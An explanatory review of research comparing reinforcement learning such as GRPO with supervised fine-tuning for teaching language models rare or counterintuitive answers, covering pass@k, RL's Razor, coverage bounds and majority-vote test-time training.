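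Runs usually learned to switch for all nine rules tested or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for only some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict a run's chance of learning before training by calculating how many groups would contain at least one winning switch. The chance was even when they expected about 35 such groups, one in ten when they expected 10, and nine in ten when they expected 80. A second winning switch in the same group added little. With the total number of attempts fixed, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

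Whether the right action is too rare to learn depends on how long the model trains. At 1 in 232, where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much training. The model also learned in cases where it had never sampled the right action. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Rewards on the other rules had presumably strengthened a general habit of changing tools after repeated failure.

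That result qualifies the table of times, because a model can still improve on a question whose right answer never appears if training includes easier questions that call for the same procedure. Improvement is less likely on an arbitrary exception, since nothing learned from other questions would point to it. The threshold of 35 groups is specific to this game and these models, which had at most 85 million weights, so it can't serve as a guide for other tasks.

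### The lending rule

Sarı's experiment with the invented lender, published in March 2026 on the site of the industry research firm AIMultiple, tested such an exception in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The model had to choose one of four decisions for each loan application. Applications from founders from Google or Facebook went to manual review regardless of the other rules, but the prompt never mentioned this. Among the other applicants, the lender rejected companies with revenue above $10 million that were burning more than 80% of it. It gave its best terms to companies with high customer ratings and a standard loan to the rest.

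Sarı generated 800 applications and used 640 for training and 160 for testing. The hidden rule applied to 36 of the test applications. GRPO used groups of eight answers, and both methods made four passes over the training set.

| | All test applications | Hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 7.1% |
| SFT | 88.3% | 85.7% |

After GRPO, the model used only two of the four decisions, rejection and the best terms. Before any training, it was already right on 91.7% of the applications that the lender should reject. RL seems to have mainly improved decisions that follow from ordinary financial reasoning. Sarı's explanation is that a low reward doesn't show the model the right decision, whereas SFT always does.

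Groups with only wrong answers may well have caused the failure, but the experiment can't establish this because Sarı doesn't report how often the starting model chose manual review. Four passes over about 160 hidden-rule applications make roughly 650 groups. If the model chose manual review 1% of the time, about 50 of these groups would contain a right answer. At 0.1%, only about 5 would. Sarı describes the accuracy before training as essentially random guessing. If the model had really chosen among the four decisions at random, 90% of the groups would have contained a right answer, and the failure would need another explanation, such as poor settings for GRPO.

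Sarı presents the work as exploratory and says that the comparison favoured SFT, since nobody tuned the RL settings or tried a more informative reward. The study used synthetic data and only one model. Some of the percentages also don't match the stated number of test cases, since no whole number out of 160 gives 43.3% or 88.3%, and none out of 36 gives 7.1% or 85.7%. The last two match 1 and 12 out of 14, so the test of the hidden rule may have been even smaller than stated.

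The gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts, so the ranking is believable for this setup, but the size of the gap may not be typical. The result also doesn't show that SFT taught more than an association between two company names and a decision, since the test applications all came from the same generator as the training ones. Sarı recommends SFT followed by RL but leaves testing that combination to future work.

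### Is it the answers or the learning rule?

SFT had two advantages in the lending experiment. It received correct answers that the model might never have produced, and its update pushes harder on improbable answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning separates these advantages by applying SFT to the model's own answers, which RL also trains on. A program samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and uses them as demonstrations.

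If the program keeps sampling until it finds a right answer, training raises log p, as Davis and Recht show, so it learns as fast as SFT per unit of training. But each right answer takes 1/p samples on average, so rare answers still take many samples to find. In the two-answer case, suppose that each unit of training uses one right answer. Raising p from 1% to 50% then takes 5.6 units but about 108 samples, the same number as plain RL with one sample per unit.

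When right answers are reasonably common, RL can have the better learning rule. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The problems were ones a program can generate and check, such as adding up the whole numbers in a range after removing some by a stated rule. In the main comparison, both methods trained on the same 73 problems, each of which the starting model had solved one to seven times in eight tries.

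On 300 new problems, GRPO reached 77.8% and rejection-sampling fine-tuning 66.9%, a gap of 10.9 points. The starting model scored 67.3%, so training on its own correct answers did not improve its accuracy. Chaudhry searched for the best settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning in 27 trial runs but used a single existing recipe for GRPO. GRPO also drew more samples in the main comparison, but that can't explain the gap, because GRPO still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of problems where both methods drew the same number.

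Part of the difference came from the age of the samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used answers from the starting model, while GRPO drew new ones from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning three times reduced the 10.9-point difference by 3.2 points. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of wrong answers, more frequent sampling, a higher learning rate and more samples.

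The simpler method may also have been hurt by keeping every correct answer, which let easy problems dominate its training set. On the set of mixed difficulty, only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from hard problems, and most of GRPO's improvement on that set was on hard problems. Other researchers have found that filtered fine-tuning is competitive with GRPO when it draws new samples every round. The evidence that GRPO's rule is better in general is therefore moderate, and here it comes from one kind of problem and one model.

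The comparison also does not extend directly to counterintuitive tasks, because the main training set excluded every problem that the starting model had failed in all eight tries. GRPO also did not raise the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Still, SFT lost here, where it had only the model's own answers, after winning by a wide margin on the lending rule, where it had outside answers. Much of its advantage on counterintuitive tasks therefore probably comes from the supplied answers, although Razin and colleagues' experiments with classifiers show that its stronger gradient also matters.

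### What wrong answers add

A correct answer can contain a bad step. Suppose two of eight car wash answers are right, and one of those two says 50 metres is an easy walk before recommending driving. Five of the six wrong answers make the same remark. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on the two right answers in full, so it makes the remark more probable in that context. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages of the six answers with the remark add up to about −1.15, so GRPO tends to make it less probable.

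GRPO generally promotes a feature if it is more common among the right answers to a question than among the wrong ones, and suppresses it if it is less common. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derived this result and tested it on a task where a program could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules. It then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter. For harder strings, the ordinary sequence of steps exceeded the length limit for answers, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several steps. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer with an invalid shortcut could still earn it.

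Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it. Both methods led the model to try many shortcuts. Most were invalid after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but under GRPO an increasing share were valid. In this experiment, GRPO's use of wrong answers helped the model select better shortcuts rather than explore more of them.

On a counterintuitive task, this kind of comparison could help remove the familiar but mistaken reasoning that remains in some right answers, but the group must still contain at least one right answer. If every answer in the group is wrong, making those answers less likely would be an unreliable way to find the right one when there are many possible answers. The lost probability is spread over all the other answers, roughly in proportion to the probability they already have, so most of it would go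 to other wrong answers.

### Rare right answers among common ones

Even a group with both right and wrong answers can reinforce the wrong thing. Suppose a model says "drive" half the time, mostly because it favours driving in general, and only 1% of its answers reach "drive" by noticing that the car has to be there. The reward is the same for both kinds of right answer. Plyusov and colleagues give a formula for how often a group of N answers contains a mixture of right and wrong ones, and so changes the weights, but misses the rare kind:

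(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Here μ is the probability of any right answer and τ is the probability of the rare kind. (This τ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) In the car wash example, the probability that a group changes the model without including the rare answer is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. Groups of two nearly always miss the rare answer, but half of them have no effect because their answers are all right or all wrong. Medium-sized groups can be the worst choice because they often change the model without including the rare answer. These updates raise the probability of the common right answers, partly at the expense of the rare one.

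*F-GRPO* multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of right answers and γ is usually 0.5, to weaken updates on questions the model mostly gets right. In training on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 from 64.1% with ordinary GRPO to 70.3%, and the success rate on a single try from 37.3% to 38.6%. The model's pass@256 was 70.5% before RL, so the main effect was to prevent a loss that ordinary GRPO caused.

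The method can't distinguish a right answer reached for a good reason from one reached for a bad reason, so in the car wash example it would only slow the growth of the general preference for driving. It also has no effect on a group in which every answer is wrong, because the advantages it multiplies are already zero.

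## How far reinforcement learning moves a model from where it started

Before Plyusov and colleagues saw GRPO lower a model's pass@256, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found such losses in many models. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, is central to a long argument over whether RL can teach a language model anything it could not already do.

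### Better with one try, worse with hundreds

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The problems ranged from school exercises to the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. They also tested programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

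RL can raise a model's average success on a single try while lowering its pass@k at large k, because pass@k at large k gives nearly full credit for a problem the model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and RL raises one to 100% and lowers the other to zero. Average success on a single try goes from 10% to 50%. With 64 tries, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

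*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls this pattern winner-take-all. RL reinforces answers to problems that the starting model often solves, and those updates make correct answers to harder problems less likely. Some of the loss may come from changes in the probability of individual words. Huang, Xu and colleagues found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) that GRPO gradually suppresses improbable uses of words like "wait" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. Rewarding randomness in general made training collapse sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words. Protecting only the more plausible of the improbable words kept training stable and raised the average on five mathematics tests by 2.66 points over earlier methods. On the car wash question, a "wait" after "it is only 50 metres" may give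 the model its best chance to correct its reasoning and account for the car.

Yue and colleagues got similar results with six RL algorithms, and using groups of 32 answers instead of eight helped only slightly. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to preserve what the model could already do.

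Verma later repeated the experiment on Qwen3-14B and found the same crossing, but this adds little evidence because the drop in pass@64, from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems, is a difference of one problem.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, meaning one trained by SFT on another model's outputs. DeepSeek had made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every number of attempts, whereas an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not.

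Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, compared trained models with their starting models on problems chosen to be too hard for the starting models. They collected 181 secondary-school competition problems, each of which at least one small open model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. They then gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at the problems its starting model had failed.

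| Starting model | Later training | Problems failed before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, three versions | 115 | 5% to 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RL | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The RL runs started from models that had already learned from a stronger model, so the easiest gains may already have been made. Still, the gap is large, and it is consistent with the result on the lending rule, where again only SFT had outside answers. These problems are hard for small models, but nothing suggests that they are counterintuitive.

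### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model on 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The pass@k curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, so guessing doesn't explain the main result.

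Lucky guesses would be a much bigger problem on a counterintuitive question with few possible answers. A model that picks randomly between "walk" and "drive" has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, which is what pass@8 measures. A high pass@8 on such a question would show that the model produces right answers for RL to reinforce, but not that any of them came from good reasoning.

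A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes more generally that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so "cannot solve" means "cannot solve with this much sampling". Another team had reported that its RL-trained model solved four AIME problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, and it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120, according to their paper's website.

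The researchers are more cautious on their website than in the paper, which describes the trained models' abilities as bounded by the base model. On the website, they say they are not claiming that RL can never go further. They think RL might find an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, given millions of samples, but is extremely unlikely to find one with a probability of one in ten billion.

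Lists of newly solved problems can also mislead, because selecting for success includes some good luck. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that one modified model had solved at least once in 16 attempts and two others had not. The model's success rate on these problems was 9.4% in those attempts but only 3.6% with 256 samples. *MATH-Beyond* selects problems on which the starting models score zero, so its selection can include some bad luck. A model with a one-in-1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 63% chance of solving it in the next 1,024. The starting model might therefore have solved some of the 5% to 10% of problems that the smaller RL models solved if it had been given a second round of attempts. Longer training of one of those RL models raised its total from nine problems to eleven,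 too few to conclude much about the effect of training length.

### Where reinforcement learning went further

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success on a task that looked out of reach. Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write each machine as a program in a language invented for the study, so it could not have read any solutions. In the main task, the machine had to accept only tapes containing a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, and training it using GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs did not help.

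Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, setting the reward to the share of test cases that a program handled correctly. Training with this reward alone stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. When they continued from that point with the strict reward, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct for about 450 steps. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test problem. Each step scored 768 programs, so even a 0.1% success rate would have produced at least one correct program in about half the steps. Partial credit seems to have made correct programs common enough for the strict reward to reinforce them.

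Practice on easier tasks also worked if the tasks were of the right kind. Practice at recognising colour patterns led to near-complete success on the main task, but practice at reading the tape as a binary number did not, although the two easier tasks were about equally difficult. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also failed, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

This is strong evidence against a fixed limit at the starting model's pass@128. It is weaker evidence about counterintuitive tasks, because a puzzle in a new language is unfamiliar but may not have one tempting wrong answer. Partial credit also helps only when some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and no answer is halfway between "walk" and "drive". On a task with an arbitrary exception, the familiar rule might pass most of the tests, and partial credit would then reinforce the mistake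 that training was supposed to remove.

RL can also take a model beyond what it could do at the start by teaching it to combine steps it already knows. In the letter-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for operations on strings of text in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Once a model knew the individual operations, RL taught it to apply them in sequence, including in longer sequences than it had seen in training. The ability carried over to a different task whose individual operations the model knew. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

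Other experiments had less success, perhaps because of which answers RL could reward. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills mostly failed at problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the single skills, but that practice on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five sub-problems brought no improvement unless earlier SFT had included chains of two, even though the model could do each part. So RL can probably teach a model to combine skills only if it rewards combined answers and the model already produces a few of them. Programs may be easier to combine than arguments. After RL on six separate kinds of physics simulation, Sun and colleagues'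 model solved 60% to 70% of problems in several pairings it had never practised.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports an unusually wide gap between an RL model and its starting model when both get many attempts. It trained a 27-billion-weight model to write formal specifications of what a program should do, first by SFT and then by RL. Given 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the RL model solved 96.3% and the starting model 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, partly because the RL model had almost no problems left to solve, but the RL model solved more problems in eight attempts than the starting model did in 256.

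The evidence from agents, which act over several turns by searching or using tools, is weaker than it first appears. *KARL* (2026) reports a search agent that scored higher with two attempts after RL than its starting model did with 16. But Yue and colleagues often found that the starting model overtook the RL-trained one only at tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 may be too few. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed up to 64 attempts per question on one group of 100 questions. The agent solved 77 before training, 81 after RL and 73 after SFT. After RL, it solved five questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved, a difference that chance could easily produce. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from RL mainly to better execution of long tasks and recovery from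 errors, and finds that the gains can shrink or reverse when the agent may take only a few turns.

### RL's Razor

Most questions have many acceptable answers, and RL tends to settle on those the starting model was already likely to give. Shenfeld and colleagues call this tendency RL's Razor. More exactly, among the answer distributions that solve a task, RL tends towards the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

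Suppose a model's answers to the car wash question are divided as follows:

| Answer | Before training | Closest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 90% | 0% |
| Drive, because it is quicker | 8% | 80% |
| Drive, because the car has to be there | 2% | 20% |

The model earns a reward for "drive" whichever of the two reasons it gives. Among the distributions that always earn this reward, the closest to the starting model keeps the reasons in their original ratio of four to one. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, compared with ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, for a model that always gives the good reason. The closest solution is right every time on this question, but four times in five it relies on an assumption that would fail if the errand were to buy a gift card. Training on a demonstration containing the good reason would move the model towards the more distant solution.

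Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution that the model can represent. They assume a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, a convex set of possible models (roughly, one without gaps) and some technical conditions. They treat training as a repeated cycle of keeping the rewarded answers and fitting the model to them. Ordinary gradient steps, by contrast, favor right answers that are already common. If each answer has its own score, as in the earlier calculations, a right answer's score rises in proportion to how common it is, so the good reason would end up with less than its 20%.

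In experiments, staying close to the starting model protected old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. After RL, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT performed similarly on the new tasks only by losing some of the old abilities, and the loss was sharpest in mathematics.

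In one experiment, a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing was trained to tell even digits from odd ones. It could name any digit of the right kind, so the task had many correct solutions. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. With language models the figure was 71%. The small network forgot even less with SFT than with RL when the SFT labels were chosen to be as close as possible to its own tendencies. Training on answers near the model's own therefore protects old abilities. RL does this automatically, and SFT can do it if the labels are chosen for that purpose.

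Staying close to the starting model also preserves its old assumptions, because KL divergence treats a change to a mistaken rule of thumb the same as a change to useful knowledge. KL divergence also doesn't indicate whether RL will reach a solution at all. The smallest KL divergence between the starting model and one that is always right is ln(1/p), where p is the total probability the starting model gives to all right answers. This is 0.7 if p is one half and 13.8 if p is one in a million. Shenfeld and colleagues used small language models and no tasks designed to contradict what the model assumed, so the size of the effect on counterintuitive tasks is unknown.

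### How many samples a poor start costs

Coverage theory relates the number of samples RL needs to how likely the starting model is to give good answers. Its main quantity, the coverage coefficient C*, compares the probabilities that the best allowed model and the starting model assign to the best allowed model's answers. If the best allowed model always gives the same answer, and the starting model gives that answer with probability p, then C* is 1/p.

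*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the cost. The learner can draw answers from a model and ask for an answer's reward. It tries to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and it can adjust d numbers to do so. The proof hides one good answer among Y possible ones. For problems of this kind, any method that reliably gets close to the best achievable result must do one of two things. It must ask for at least Y/8 rewards, or it must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of

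C*, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2)

Scoring an eighth of all possible answers is impractical when answers are long, so the learner has to rely on drawing samples. The exponential terms matter when the penalty is strong or the model has few adjustable parameters. At β = 0.1, for example, the middle term is only 148, because the penalty keeps even the best allowed model fairly close to the starting model. With a weak penalty and a large enough d, C* is the smallest of the three terms. An answer that is 100 times rarer then requires about 100 times as many samples, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

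This is a worst case, so other problems may need less search. The successful experiments avoided a long search by changing the problem. In Manufactoria, partial credit let the model learn from incorrect programs, and training on related puzzles made correct programs more likely before the main training began. Giving the model a demonstration removes the need to search.

The theory also suggests that a starting model's pass@k should predict how well RL will work. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

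### A test on a web agent

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (July 2026) proposed an even simpler check to run before training. It measures the difference between a model's average success when it samples and its success when it takes the most probable token at every step. They tested it on Qwen3-VL, a model with 4 billion weights that had already learned by SFT to complete small web tasks by clicking and typing.

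On 11 tasks that Gan and colleagues describe as largely mastered, the model's best guess succeeded in 27 of 55 trials (49%), while sampling succeeded in 32% to 38%. None of 18 GRPO runs reliably improved the results. The best run succeeded in two more trials, and large training steps made the results much worse.

Gan and colleagues then searched 119 tasks for ones where sampling beat the best guess, and selected ten. When the task was to draw a line, for example, the best guess always failed but sampling succeeded more than half the time. With the same training recipe, success on the ten tasks rose from 20% to 42% in the best of six runs, and four of the other five runs gained at least 12 points. The training setup evidently worked, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the tasks.

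It is less certain that the cause was a lack of better answers to sample. The agent failed half its trials, so it had not mastered its tasks. Gan and colleagues also scored every run by its best guess, whereas GRPO acts on sampled answers. Training could therefore have raised sampled success on the first set from 35% to 49% without changing the score.

For counterintuitive tasks, the size of the gap matters as well as its direction. A model that says "drive" 10% of the time passes the check, because its most likely answer is always wrong but sampling is sometimes right. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of saying "drive" technically passes too, but RL would almost certainly not help it. The line-drawing task is at the easy end of this range, because its right answers already had more than half the probability. In a separate pilot on five tasks, expert demonstrations raised the model's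 success rate from 50% to 80%, and GRPO did not improve on any of the starting points Gan and colleagues tried. The pilot had only 30 trials, so it is suggestive at most.

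## When the reward misses or shares the wrong assumption

RL fails if the model never samples a right answer, but it can also fail if the model samples one and the reward function doesn't score it as correct. The car wash model with a 10% chance of answering "drive" samples the right answer often enough, but if the reward goes to "walk", more sampling makes training reinforce the mistake more reliably.

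A program that compares responses with a stored correct answer won't make this error, but someone has to supply that answer. Several methods need no answer key because they take the reward from the model itself.

### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without using the correct answers. The model samples 64 answers to each question, and a program treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the answers, and the process repeats with the updated model.

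This worked surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored almost as high as it did after RL on the true answers.

According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), such training helps only if the majority answer is right more often than a single answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model casts 15 independent votes. If each vote has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 95% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, that falls to 5%. With 51 votes, the figures are 99.9% and 0.1%. For the car wash model, which has a 10% chance of answering "drive", a majority of 15 would be right about three times in 100,000.

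When the majority is wrong on a two-answer question, a majority-vote reward exactly reverses the training. Suppose a group of 15 has five answers of "drive", which is correct, and ten of "walk". With a correct reward, GRPO gives each "drive" an advantage of 1.41 and each "walk" −0.71. The majority-vote reward reverses both signs, so the next vote is even more likely to be wrong. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that on average this kind of training moves a two-answer model away from 50%, towards whichever answer it already favours.

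In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the error caused by drawing too few votes from the error that remains however many are drawn. Their method trains more cautiously on questions where the votes are split. It would give little protection on the car wash question, where the majority looks reliable because nine votes in ten agree on "walk".

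In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three small models did on individual mathematics problems during this training. The models were right from the start on 44.5% of the problems, got worse on 21.6% and newly learned only 0.7%. Most of the decline was in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in its overall score on the same test from 43.9% to 52.1%, so either many of the losses were small or the classification overstates them.

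On the MATH-500 problems where Llama ended up worse or had always been wrong, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the final third. A faulty reward can therefore make right answers so rare that even a correct reward would have little left to reinforce. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage partly by giving a small reward to minority answers, but only those with at least a quarter of the votes, so an answer with 10% would usually not receive it.

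With long training, majority voting can fail completely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting worked as well as RL with the true answers. Later, the votes agreed more and more while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings only delayed this to about 1,000 steps. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but not with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to how training on one problem affects others, which can end with the model giving the same answer to every problem.

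*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a trained Qwen2.5-3B model that correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its sampled answers agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority voting can strengthen errors, but it helped a lot on the AIME, even though only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still right, because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose 11 of 64 answers agree on one wrong number, four are right and 49 are other wrong numbers. Majority voting correctly gives those 49 no reward, so 77% of the rewards are right.

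This is only a partial explanation, because the four right answers in that group also earn nothing, and the only answer training reinforces is wrong. Errors on a counterintuitive question are also unlikely to be so scattered. If 58 of the 64 answers are "walk", which is wrong, and six are "drive", which is right, all 64 rewards are wrong.

The rest of the explanation seems to be that training on one question affects the model's answers to others. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding answers it was confident in. Its best guess changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident in its original guess. Yet when they trained the model by majority vote on 32 problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong, its scores on two other mathematics tests went up.

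Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches. In their batches, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. Wrong labels on unrelated questions push the model in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel. Correct labels push partly in the same direction, so their effects add up. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

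They also compared random reward errors with errors that follow a rule. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the expected update pointing in its original direction. They then reversed the same share by penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, and the update's cosine similarity with the original direction fell to 0.29. With about 30% reversed this way, the similarity was slightly negative.

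Errors on a counterintuitive task are also likely to have something in common. If a training set contains hundreds of questions about short errands, and the model judges all of them by distance, the wrong votes will reinforce that habit. If it contains a single car wash question among hundreds of ordinary ones, training on the others might correct the model's answer to it. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they did not train on any.

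Correct rewards still had an advantage on ordinary mathematics. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. This rose to 77.2% after training with rewards based on majority votes and to 84.5% after training with rewards based on the true answers.

### False rewards on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Majority votes are at least related to correctness. Other researchers had reported that models improved even with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, mostly with Qwen models on mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether this depends on what they call model-task alignment, meaning how good the model already is at the task. They measured it by pass@k before training. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

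| Reward | MATH-500 | SynLogic puzzles | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 1.5% | 17.2% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 42.6% | 79.6% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Random | 57.5% | 10.2% | 30.8% |
| For wrong answers | 57.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| For format only | 55.3% | 1.5% | 21.6% |

Every reward, including the one for wrong answers, improved Qwen's performance on mathematics, where it was already strong. Only the correct reward made a large difference on the unfamiliar logic puzzles of SynLogic. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker at mathematics, and the three false rewards slightly lowered its score on MATH-500.

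False rewards can raise Qwen's score even on a test it has not memorised. Rewarding wrong answers raised its score from 27.2% to 60.8% on a set of questions about newly defined operations, none of which Qwen could complete word for word when given the first part. Memorisation may still have contributed to the effect on MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 21.2% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

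The counterfactual questions, which ask a model to reason from premises that contradict facts, are the closest of these to a counterintuitive task. Wu and colleagues count them as a familiar task because Qwen usually got them right at least once in several attempts (a high pass@k). Yet majority voting did not help, while the correct reward raised the score by 62 points. Pass@k may be the wrong measure for predicting whether voting will work. The car wash model with a 10% chance of answering "drive" has a pass@8 of 57%, but its majority answer would almost always be wrong.

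The comparison is indirect, because Wu and colleagues trained the models on SynLogic puzzles and used the counterfactual questions only as a test. Voting also failed on the puzzles, so the models may have learned little from it that could transfer to those questions. Still, the result gives no reason to expect the surprising gains on mathematics to carry over to tasks where the model's usual answer is wrong.

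### Right answers from wrong assumptions

Even a program that has the correct answer can reward a faulty method if it checks only the final answer. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the two threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. The program would reward the method on the first fraction and penalise it on the second, so what a model learns depends on how often each kind of fraction appears in training.

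A varied set of fractions would soon expose the mistake, but counterintuitive questions are harder to balance. If a training set contains only riddles in their original form, a model can earn every reward by looking for a trick, but that habit causes errors on altered riddles. The reward would be accurate on every training question, so the problem would appear only when the questions changed.

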